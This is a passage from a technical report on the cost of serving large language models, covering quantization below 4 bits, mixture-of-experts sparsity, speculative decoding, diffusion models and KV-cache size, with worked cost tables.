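Averages of this kind, mostly from multiple-choice tests, probably understate the loss in demanding work. *ProQuant* (2026) tested models of about 30 billion parameters on tasks that require written solutions. When an existing method compressed one model to 2.5 bits per weight, the model's score on school mathematics fell only from 96.4 to 95.5 percent. Its score on harder competition problems fell from 95.4 to 39.8 percent, and its score on a test of calling software tools fell from 63.0 to 29.8.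 *ProQuant*'s own method does much better with even fewer bits, but the loss is still considerable. An automated researcher depends on the abilities that declined most in these tests.

Published results for frontier-size models are harder to interpret. Unsloth, a company that releases compressed versions of open models, advertises a "1-bit" version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that takes up 192 gigabytes instead of 671 and outscores GPT-4.5 at programming. With 671 billion parameters, that averages 2.3 bits per weight, because many layers keep higher precision. The comparison with another company's model also doesn't measure how much ability DeepSeek-V3.1 lost in compression.

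Moxin, another publisher of compressed models, reduced the related DeepSeek-V3-0324 to a true average of 1.76 bits per weight. This version scored between 78 and 79 percent on Winogrande, a common-sense test on which random guessing would score 50 percent. A version of about the same size made with a standard recipe scored 73 percent. Careful allocation of the bits therefore helps at this scale too, but a good score on such an easy test can hide large losses on other tasks.

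### What is left below 4 bits

Going from 4 bits to 1 cuts the weight data read from memory by at most a factor of four. Storing the scales adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so the sizes are 4.25 and 1.25 bits and the factor is 3.4. Speed improves less because the chip has to unpack the weights. When Maskey and colleagues ran their 31-billion-parameter model for a single user on one GPU, it produced 35 tokens a second at 4 bits and 61 at 1 bit, a 1.7-fold gain.

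The saving shrinks further if the 1-bit model needs more parameters to keep its abilities. In their fit for k-means formats, it needs 2.3 times as many as a 4-bit model, which cuts the memory saving from 3.4-fold to about 1.5-fold. One reason to expect it to need more parameters is that a 1-bit weight can hold at most one bit of factual knowledge. But the factor of 2.3 may be too high for a model the size of Kimi K2.6, because it comes from small models with little training, and larger models tolerate low precision better.

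Kimi K2.6 on one rack gives an idea of how this would affect cost. The table shows the time for a full cycle in milliseconds, assuming the arithmetic is no faster at 1 bit than at 4.

| | 200 requests | 869 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 969 | 1,304 | 3,000 |
| 1 bit, same number of parameters | 317 | 1,304 | 3,000 |
| 1 bit, 2.3 times the parameters | 690 | 3,000 | 6,900 |

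With 200 requests, a 1-bit model that lost no ability would cost a third as much to run. On a full rack it would save nothing, and if it needed more weights to keep the same ability, the extra arithmetic would make it cost more than twice as much.

Real servers use their memory bandwidth less efficiently than this ideal one, so they have more to gain. With the efficiencies Epoch AI measured, quartering the weight traffic at 869 requests would cut the cycle from about 4.3 seconds to 2.2. Adding the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token raises those times to 9.3 and 7.2 seconds, a saving of just under a quarter. Using fewer bits per weight also leaves more room for the KV cache or lets the model fit on fewer chips, which mostly helps operators who can't fill a large cluster.

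Using fewer bits would save money on a full rack only if it also made the arithmetic faster. The GB200 has circuits for 4-bit numbers but none for smaller ones, and its 4-bit circuits are useful only if the activations are also in 4 bits, as in the version of Moonshot's model that Nvidia describes in *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*. A chip could in principle handle ternary weights without multiplication, since multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 only requires subtracting, skipping or adding a number. If a chip built for ternary weights did the arithmetic four times as fast, a ternary model 2.3 times as large as the 4-bit original would cost about 1.7 times less to run on a full rack. Maskey and colleagues note that new hardware formats are expensive and slow to develop, and chip makers have little reason to add one while the largest ternary models have only 20 billion parameters.

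## How much can be saved by using only part of the network?

Using a sparse network always cuts the arithmetic because each token passes through only some of the weights, whereas storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't always do so. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token.

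Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, give the usual form. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a small matrix to get a score sᵢ for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts

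output = Σ gᵢ · expertᵢ(x)

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two do no arithmetic for this token.

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, and the rest stay useless. Developers therefore add a penalty during training:

penalty = E · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

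E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if they share the work evenly and 4 if one expert does everything. DeepSeek also adjusts a bias on each expert's score to even out the load. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a method that sets the allocation from the distribution of router scores.

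Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that one shared expert works best, while *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found that shared experts never helped and often hurt. Both teams agree that the number and size of the other experts matter far more.

### The active share has stopped falling

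| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
| Inkling | 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
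| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The active share fell more than fivefold between DeepSeekMoE and Kimi K2, but none of the 2026 models in the table has a lower share than Kimi K2. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) describes the share as still falling because it counts only the experts that the router chooses among. By that measure, Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 experts (2.1 percent) and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 (1.8 percent). The share of all parameters is a better guide to cost because attention and the shared experts run for every token.

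In Kimi K3, these permanent parts make up more than half of the active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives each expert's dimensions as 3,584 by 3,072. If each expert has three such matrices, as is usual, the 16 chosen experts in each of 92 layers total about 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion active parameters are used for every token. Halving the number of chosen experts would therefore cut the arithmetic per token by less than a quarter, not counting attention over earlier tokens.

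### How much arithmetic a sparse model saves

Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured what they call efficiency leverage, which is the computing power a dense model needs to reach a certain loss, divided by what a sparse model needs. For a training budget of 10²² operations and experts of the best size, their fitted formula works out at roughly

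leverage = (A + 0.016)^(−0.65)

where A is the share of experts in use, including shared ones.

| Share of experts in use | 10% | 5% | 3.1% | 0.8% | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11 | 15 |

To test the prediction, the researchers trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on a trillion tokens each, the sparse model had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests. The sparse model needs about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as the dense one, but nearly three times as much memory.

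The 0.016 in the formula makes the gain level off once fewer than about 2 percent of experts are in use. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the researchers chose a formula that levels off, and their sparsest models, which used 0.8 percent of experts, still had the lowest loss. Leverage also grows with the training budget, and Kimi K2's budget was about 300 times larger than the one assumed here.

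Other studies have not found a point where adding experts stops lowering the loss. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that using one expert in 48 takes 1.69 times less computing power than using one in 8, 1.39 times less than one in 16 and 1.15 times less than one in 32. Each doubling of the number of experts therefore cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.2. Li and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs, with at most 300 million active parameters, and found gains from adding experts up to a total of 128 expert parameters for each one in use.

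*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) also found that the sparsest models considered were the best for a fixed number of operations. With a fixed budget of five days on four servers instead, a less sparse model was best, because very sparse ones used the chips poorly. The calculation covers training, but serving a sparse model raises the same kind of problem.

### More experts help recall more than reasoning

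A lower loss does not guarantee better reasoning. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mixture of Parrots* that models with experts of a certain width can't solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and links), however many experts they have, while a slightly wider dense model solves them easily. In their experiments, adding experts kept improving memorization, but reasoning levelled off.

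Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts can even make reasoning worse. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the training loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. Programming tests showed a similar reversal in models with many active parameters. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline in mathematics.

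The cause may be a lack of data rather than sparsity itself. With a fixed amount of text, adding experts leaves fewer training tokens for each one. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, and Nakamura and colleagues expect more data to favour sparser models. Repeating text is a poor substitute for new text, since sparse models overfit to repeated data more than dense ones do, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026).

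Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15 per parameter, which may be slightly below the best ratio for reasoning, 20 per parameter. Kimi K3 would need 56 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. But the rule comes from far smaller models with 16 layers, and it may not hold for models of this size.

Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. If that holds at larger scale, developers can't keep cutting active parameters and making up for it by adding inactive ones.

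### A batch uses nearly every expert

A sparse model saves arithmetic for every token, but it saves memory traffic only when few tokens run together. The chance that a token does not use a particular expert is 1 − k/E. If B tokens choose independently, the chance that none of them uses it is (1 − k/E)^B. The expected share of experts that the server has to read from memory is therefore

share read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

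For Kimi K2, with 8 of 384 experts per token, this gives:

| Tokens per step | Share of experts read | Experts read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 8 |
| 10 | 19% | 7.3 |
| 100 | 88% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.4 |

With 100 tokens, the server reads almost the whole model, but each expert processes only about two tokens. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, which slightly lowers the share read. *SlimWise* (Park, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) measured about 75 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at a batch size of 64, compared with the 87 percent the formula gives.

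Keeping the arithmetic units busy therefore takes a very large batch. *FORGE* (2026) estimates from measurements on an H100 that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs about 16,384 tokens per step, more than 50 times the 300 or so that a dense model needs. Input tokens count towards this total if the server processes them alongside output tokens.

### When a dense model would be cheaper

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who work at the chip maker AMD, argue in *The qs Inequality* that a dense model is often cheaper to run than a sparse model of equal quality. They estimate from older experiments that the dense model needs roughly four to five times as many parameters as the sparse model uses for each token. For Kimi K2.6, a factor of five gives a dense model with 160 billion parameters. This model would do five times as much arithmetic with its weights, but would have to read only a sixth as much weight data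 for a large batch. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that a dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 would produce 4.5 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 at a context of 128,000 tokens.

But that calculation covers only decode. Prefill involves far more arithmetic, which favours the sparse model. The table gives cycle times in milliseconds for both models, using the earlier example of one rack, with 8,000 input tokens per request. It assumes that the two models have the same attention and KV cache.

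| | 50 requests | 200 requests | 869 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 894 | 969 | 1,304 |
| Dense model, 160 billion parameters | 235 | 940 | 4,084 |

The dense model is almost four times cheaper with 50 requests, and the sparse one is three times cheaper with 869. With the hardware efficiencies that Epoch AI measured, the break-even point rises from about 200 requests to about 520. A lab that runs thousands of automated researchers would be well above it at this context length. (For a single user without batching, the sparse model wins again in decode, because it reads only the experts it needs.)

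Inactive experts also take up memory that could hold the KV caches of more requests. This is mainly a problem for small operators. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, which is only 4 percent of the rack's 13.4 terabytes but would leave little room for anything else on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total.

Traffic between chips affects large operators too. In Kimi K2, each token's list of 7,168 numbers goes to 8 experts in each of 60 layers, mostly on other chips, and the results come back. That makes about 3.4 million numbers each way per token. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) calculates how sparse a model can be before this traffic leaves the chips idle. For servers with Nvidia's H800 chip on an ordinary data-centre network, the limit was about 7 percent active, and Step-3's designers chose 8 percent.

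Faster links and better designs can lower this limit. Kimi K3 compresses each token to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the chosen experts, so it can use 16 experts with the same traffic as Kimi K2's 8. Moonshot AI still recommends running it on at least 64 chips connected by fast links.

### Removing experts altogether

A developer can also delete the experts that contribute least. Park and colleagues ranked the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the size of their outputs, weighted by how strongly the router favoured them, and removed the lowest-ranked half. Each token still used eight experts, so the amount of computation per token stayed the same and prefill was no faster.

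The accuracy scores did not reflect how much the length of the answers changed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy stayed close to the original, but the median answer grew from 2,400 tokens to 6,600. On a programming test, the median answer shrank from 2,300 tokens to 300, and accuracy fell modestly.

Park and colleagues therefore kept the full model for prefill, used the smaller one only for decode, and gave it a short round of distillation. This made decode up to 1.81 times faster with little loss of accuracy, and brought the length of answers closer to normal. Without the distillation, answers would be 2.75 times as long, so each mathematics problem would take about 1.5 times as long to answer despite the faster decode.

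### Pruning single weights

Pruning can also set individual weights to zero, but the positions of the zeros then have to be stored. If half the weights of a 4-bit model are zero, the remaining values take up 2 bits per original weight and a map of their positions takes 1 more, for a total of 3 bits. Quantizing every weight to 3 bits saves the same amount of memory, and the best rounding methods do so with little damage.

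Ordinary GPU circuits can't skip zeros that are scattered at random. Nvidia's recent chips can skip them in a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In principle this doubles the speed of the arithmetic. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, tested both scattered and 2:4 zeros on the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, without retraining. Zeroing the half of the weights that mattered least, wherever they were, raised the model's perplexity (lower is better) from 5.68 to 7.26. The 2:4 pattern raised it to 11.53 and made the whole model only 1.24 times faster.

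### Skipping neurons and layers

For any token, many of the values inside a feed-forward network are close to zero, so the chip can skip the weights that would multiply them. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set 40 to 50 percent of these values to zero with little loss of quality. Decoding became up to 1.5 times faster at 40 percent and up to 1.8 times faster at 50 percent.

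These gains are for a single user. Different tokens need different weights, so the formula for experts also applies here. If each token needs a random half of the weights, five tokens together need 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent, of them. On a busy server the method would have to save arithmetic instead, which is difficult when every token skips a different set of weights.

Easy tokens may not need every layer. In early exit, the model skips the remaining layers for a token once its prediction seems settled. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) reported speed-ups of up to three times with a controlled loss of quality, on models much smaller than today's. However, later tokens still need keys and values from the skipped layers, and the server must still read those layers if any other request in the batch uses them.

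Skipping is easier to schedule when the amount is fixed in advance. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, trained models in which a router sends only a set number of tokens through certain layers, and the rest skip them. Some of these models matched ordinary ones trained with the same computing power and were more than 50 percent faster per step when generating text. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) applies a similar idea to experts. Each token can use up to eight, but some of the choices are empty, so the average token uses four. Such methods save arithmetic, so they could lower costs on a full rack, but there is little evidence yet from large models.

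### How much sparser models can become

Kimi K3 uses about 2 percent of its experts per token, counting the two shared ones that SemiAnalysis lists. By Tian and colleagues' formula, using 0.8 percent, the lowest share they tested, would cut the arithmetic needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.3. Even an unlimited number of inactive experts would cut it only by a factor of 1.7.

Even the first of these steps, cutting arithmetic by a factor of 1.3 at the same loss, would require a model with about 5.4 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as now. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would also need more than 100 trillion training tokens, about seven times as many as Kimi K2 had. Without that much good text, the extra experts would probably help more with facts than with reasoning, and an automated researcher can look up many of the facts it needs.

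## How much can be saved by producing several tokens at once?

Speculative decoding saves memory traffic by doing more arithmetic per token, whereas sparse networks reduce that arithmetic. A small draft model guesses several tokens, and the main model checks them together, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle when batches are small.

### How the main model checks a draft

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, described the method at Google. Each round has four steps:

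1. The draft model writes a few tokens, one after another. Their number is γ.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass, as it would process input, and computes its own probabilities for each position.
3. The server goes through the guesses from left to right and accepts or rejects each one.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token, because the main model has already computed the probabilities for the next position.

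Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the main model's. The server accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

After a rejection, it draws the replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three words are possible:

| | mat | floor | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model's probability, q | 70% | 20% | 10% |
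| Main model's probability, p | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Draft model guesses it and server accepts | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Server draws it after a rejection | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The draft model guesses "mat" too often, so the server rejects two-sevenths of those guesses and replaces them with "floor" or "sofa". The resulting word probabilities equal the main model's.

This works for any two models. The chance that the draft model guesses x and the server accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Replacements add the rest of p(x), so the total probability of producing x is p(x). A bad draft model makes the method slower but doesn't change the quality of the output.

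On real servers, speculative decoding does not exactly reproduce the model's ordinary output. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found small differences in the length of answers, but changing the batch size without speculative decoding also produced such differences. They attribute them to rounding in the chip's arithmetic.

### How many tokens each pass produces

Let α be the average chance that the server accepts a guess, which is 80 percent in the example. Every pass produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first guess is right, which has probability α, and a third if the first two are right, which has probability α² if the guesses are independent. Adding these up gives

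expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Each extra guess adds less than the one before it, because it counts only if all the earlier guesses were right. Even an endless draft would produce only 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens per pass.

Drafting also takes time. If the draft model proposes γ tokens per main-model pass, and each takes a fraction c of the time of that pass, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + γc. With γ at 4 and c at 5 percent, an expected 3.4 tokens per pass makes decoding 2.8 times faster.

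A more accurate draft model can therefore give a smaller speedup. Leviathan and colleagues tested several draft models with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on translation for one user. With a 77-million-parameter draft model, the server accepted 75 percent of guesses and ran 3.4 times faster. With an 800-million-parameter draft model, it accepted 82 percent but ran only 1.7 times faster.

### From separate draft models to parallel drafters

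A separate draft model has to process the context itself, even though the main model has already done so. Later methods attach the drafter to the main model and feed it the main model's internal state. Medusa adds several prediction heads, each of which predicts a token one position further ahead than the last. EAGLE adds a single layer that drafts one token at a time. In a test on the 33-billion-parameter model Vicuna, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speed-ups of 1.8-fold with a separate draft model, 2.2-fold with Medusa and 2.8-fold with EAGLE.

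Developers usually train such layers after the main model is finished, but in multi-token prediction they train the two together, so the drafter comes with the released weights. Epoch AI thinks this may now be more common than using a separate draft model. Liu and colleagues tested it on GLM-4.5-Air, which was released with only one prediction layer. That layer was trained mainly to predict the next token, and the server had to reuse it for later ones. Acceptance fell from 92 percent for the first guess to 68 percent for the second and 38 percent for the third, and the overall speed-up was 1.3- to 1.8-fold.

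The simplest drafter copies from earlier text. If the last few tokens have appeared before, it proposes whatever followed them then. This usually works less well than EAGLE, but Liu and colleagues found that it could give up to twice EAGLE's speed-up on programming tasks where the output repeats most of the code in the prompt. That matters for coding agents, which often make small changes to long files.

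The newest drafters produce the whole draft in a single pass, so a longer draft takes hardly any more time. One of them, DFlash, fills in a block of blanks at once. But these drafters predict each position separately, so they can produce "of problem" when both "of course" and "no problem" would fit.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, fixes this by adding a small step. After the parallel pass, a light module goes through the block from left to right and adjusts each guess to fit the token before it. After choosing "of", for example, it makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. On three Qwen3 models, the server accepted 27 to 31 percent more tokens per round than with EAGLE-3, the latest version of EAGLE, and 16 to 18 percent more than with DFlash.

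Another way to avoid waiting for drafts is to prepare the next one while the main model checks the last. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made a Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost five times faster than ordinary decoding, and 30 percent faster than the best existing speculative methods. The gains were largest for small batches.

### Why the gain shrinks on a busy server

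In the example with four guesses, the main model processes five tokens in each pass to produce 3.4. It does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per output token, but needs only 30 percent as many reads of the weights and the KV cache. This is worthwhile only while arithmetic capacity would otherwise be idle.

The table applies this to Kimi K2.6 on one rack, using the same cycle times (in milliseconds) as before and excluding the time spent drafting.

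| | 200 requests | 400 requests | 869 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 969 | 1,069 | 1,304 | 3,000 |
| Speculative decoding | 349 | 697 | 1,515 | 3,487 |

Speculative decoding is 2.8 times cheaper than ordinary decoding in a batch of 200 requests, but more expensive above about 700. Its main benefit on this ideal rack is that the operator no longer needs a large batch. With about 160 requests, the rack reaches 86 percent of its maximum output under ordinary decoding, and each user gets the answer more than four times sooner than in a batch of 869.

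On real servers, speculative decoding keeps saving time at larger batch sizes. With the hardware efficiencies that Epoch AI measured, it would shorten the cycle at 869 requests from 4.3 to 2.3 seconds, and would still save time up to about 2,900 requests. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods triple decoding throughput at a fixed batch size but raise throughput on whole requests only 1.6- to 2-fold, because they don't speed up prefill. For example, if decoding takes three-quarters of the time, tripling its speed only doubles the overall speed.

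Tests on real serving software show the same decline. On school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speed-up fell from 1.73-fold for a single request to 1.21-fold for a batch of 128. The decline was steeper for drafts with several alternative branches. A tree of 21 guesses gave the best speed for one request, but the server rejected over 90 percent of the guesses, and by a batch size of 64 the tree was slower than ordinary decoding. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested programming agents based on Qwen3-8B and found that EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times faster than ordinary decoding for one request but slower above a batch size of 32. The batch size at which the speed-up disappears depends on the model, the task and the software.

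Sparse models have an extra problem at small batch sizes, because each guessed token may need different experts. If the experts for five tokens were chosen independently, the hardware would have to read the weights of about 38 experts in each sparse layer of Kimi K2, instead of 8. In practice the number is smaller, because neighbouring tokens share many experts.

DSpark limits the waste by checking fewer guesses when the server is busy. The drafter estimates the chance that each guess will be accepted if the ones before it are. If the chances for three guesses in a row are 90, 70 and 40 percent, the third is accepted only 25 percent of the time, and a busy server does better to use that slot for another user. In DeepSeek's live service, users of its V4 models got their text 57 to 85 percent faster than with the company's earlier multi-token prediction, at the same total output per server.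 This gain in speed at equal cost becomes a saving when customers need fast answers, because the older method could serve far fewer of them at once.

Long-running agents may be an exception to the rule that a full server gains nothing. If most of an agent's context is already in the KV cache, there is little prefill, and reading the cache can take longer than the arithmetic. For the Kimi example, Epoch AI's figures for decode alone are 0.5 milliseconds of cache reads and 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. If one token is guessed per pass and 80 percent of guesses are accepted, each pass produces an average of 1.8 tokens. Cache reads then fall to 0.28 milliseconds and arithmetic rises to 0.33, so the request costs a third less even in a very large batch. Longer drafts would save less because arithmetic would again be the limit.

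Most of these savings are probably already reflected in current costs. Epoch AI thinks most large providers probably use speculative decoding, so further gains have to come from better drafts.

### What limits the number of accepted tokens

Some text is hard to guess because several continuations are equally good. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves that this limits the speedup from methods that choose their guesses without randomness. The limit depends on how many tokens the main model can check at once and on the entropy of its output, which measures how unpredictable each token is.

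Checking more guesses helps so little because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each additional token. If every token had two equally likely values, covering all continuations three tokens long would take 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 guesses, and covering those four tokens long would take 30, about twice as many.

Acceptance also depends on how closely the draft model's probabilities match the main model's. Under the accept-or-resample rule, a draft model with exactly the same probabilities would never have a guess rejected, even on very unpredictable text. Such a draft model would have to be about as capable as the main one, and small models come closest to matching the main model on easy text. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, acceptance was 75 percent when the main model always chose its most likely token and 62 percent when it drew tokens at random from its probabilities.

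How well the draft model suits the main model can matter more than how predictable the text is. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a draft model of 1 billion parameters with a main model of 7 billion. Code was much more predictable than chat, with an entropy of 0.89 against 1.25 nats per token, yet the main model accepted 54 percent of guesses on code and 57 percent on chat. Other studies usually find higher acceptance on code, so this result may be specific to that draft model.

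Liu and colleagues estimated how much faster decoding could get with existing drafters if a server could perfectly predict, at each position, whether EAGLE or copying would do better and how many guesses would be right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, decoding would be up to 4.9 times faster than ordinary decoding and up to 2.2 times faster than the best fixed method. The largest gains were in code editing. No real predictor could be perfect, and the figures assume that switching between methods adds no overhead.

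### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes a whole block of text in parallel, without a second model to check it. Google released one, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how it works. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens. In each pass, it processes the prompt and the whole block, including later positions, and predicts a token for every position at once. The sampler updates the block with these predictions before the next pass. The passes stop when the model is confident about the entire block, which takes about 12 passes on average. The finished block then goes into the KV cache, and the model starts on the next one.

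Within a pass, the model chooses each token independently of the others, so it can produce tokens that don't fit together, as a parallel drafter can. Later passes can fix this, but the output is not guaranteed to be the same as a sequential model's.

DiffusionGemma allows an unusually fair comparison because Google made it by retraining Gemma 4, a sparse model with 25 billion parameters, and it can still generate tokens one at a time. The table separates the loss due to retraining from the loss due to generating tokens in parallel.

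| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, sequential | DiffusionGemma, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3% | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 82.3% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service agent) | 85.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Performance barely differs on easy problems. On competition mathematics, most of the loss comes from writing tokens in parallel, while on programming and agent work, most of it comes from retraining. A longer training run might reduce the loss from retraining, which used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

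For one user on an H100, DiffusionGemma produces about 1,480 tokens a second. Gemma 4 produces 204 with ordinary decoding and 303 with multi-token prediction. Each DiffusionGemma pass takes 3.2 times as long as an ordinary decoding pass but yields about 20 tokens.

### Does diffusion cut cost or only delay?

DiffusionGemma's high speed depends on idle arithmetic units even more than speculative decoding does. It processes each position about 13 times before the text is final, so it does roughly 13 times as much arithmetic per output token as a sequential model. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests, although Google had not tuned the diffusion software for large batches. If Kimi K2.6 needed 13 times as much arithmetic for decoding, the time per request on a full rack would rise from 1.5 to 7.5 milliseconds.

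Shorter answers make up for part of this. Across seven tests, DiffusionGemma averaged 4,000 tokens per question, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4, but the shorter reasoning probably also explains some of its lower scores. Diffusion also reads the KV cache far less often, which could make it better suited to agents with very long contexts. Google has not yet tested this under realistic traffic.

Older diffusion models lost their advantage at even smaller batch sizes. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the fastest diffusion method beat a sequential model only up to a batch size of two with long prompts and four with short ones. The rise to about 32 suggests progress, but the two tests used different models, chips and software. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) cites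 Nvidia's claim that its Nemotron Diffusion models have two to eight times the throughput of similar sequential models at similar quality. In Google's tests, the 14-billion-parameter version produced fewer than two tokens per pass.

Commercial prices leave the size of the saving uncertain. The start-up Inception released Mercury 3, a much larger diffusion model, in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model produces 1,068 tokens a second and equals or exceeds the quality of two small commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The regular price is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with half off at launch. According to Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, the discounted input price is the same as the two rivals', so the regular input price is twice theirs. But this comparison is of input prices,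 while diffusion changes only how a model writes output, and a new company may also set its prices below cost.

On a full server, arithmetic limits how much parallel writing can save. A diffusion model processes every position in the block on every pass, so even if it finished each block in one pass, it would do as much arithmetic per token as a sequential model of the same size. To be cheaper than the sequential model, it would have to write fewer tokens or save enough on cache reads. An operator with a model like DiffusionGemma, which can write both ways, could use parallel writing when the server is lightly loaded and sequential writing when it is busy.

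## How far can the memory of context be compressed?

Producing several tokens per pass reduces how often a server reads the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Compressing the cache reduces how much the server reads each time. In ordinary attention, its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, gives a common configuration of eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each and 2 bytes per number. Storing both a key and a value for each head takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or about 250 kilobytes per token in a model with 61 layers.

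Kimi K2.6, the model in the worked example, also has 61 layers but stores only 576 one-byte numbers in each, or about 35 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, stores 890 bytes per token.

| Cache size | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common configuration, 61 layers | 2.0 GB | 32 GB | 250 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 GB | 4.5 GB | 35 GB |
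| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.007 GB | 0.11 GB | 0.89 GB |

Kimi K2.6 accepts at most 256,000 tokens, so the last figure in its row only shows what its format would need.

### What a long context costs

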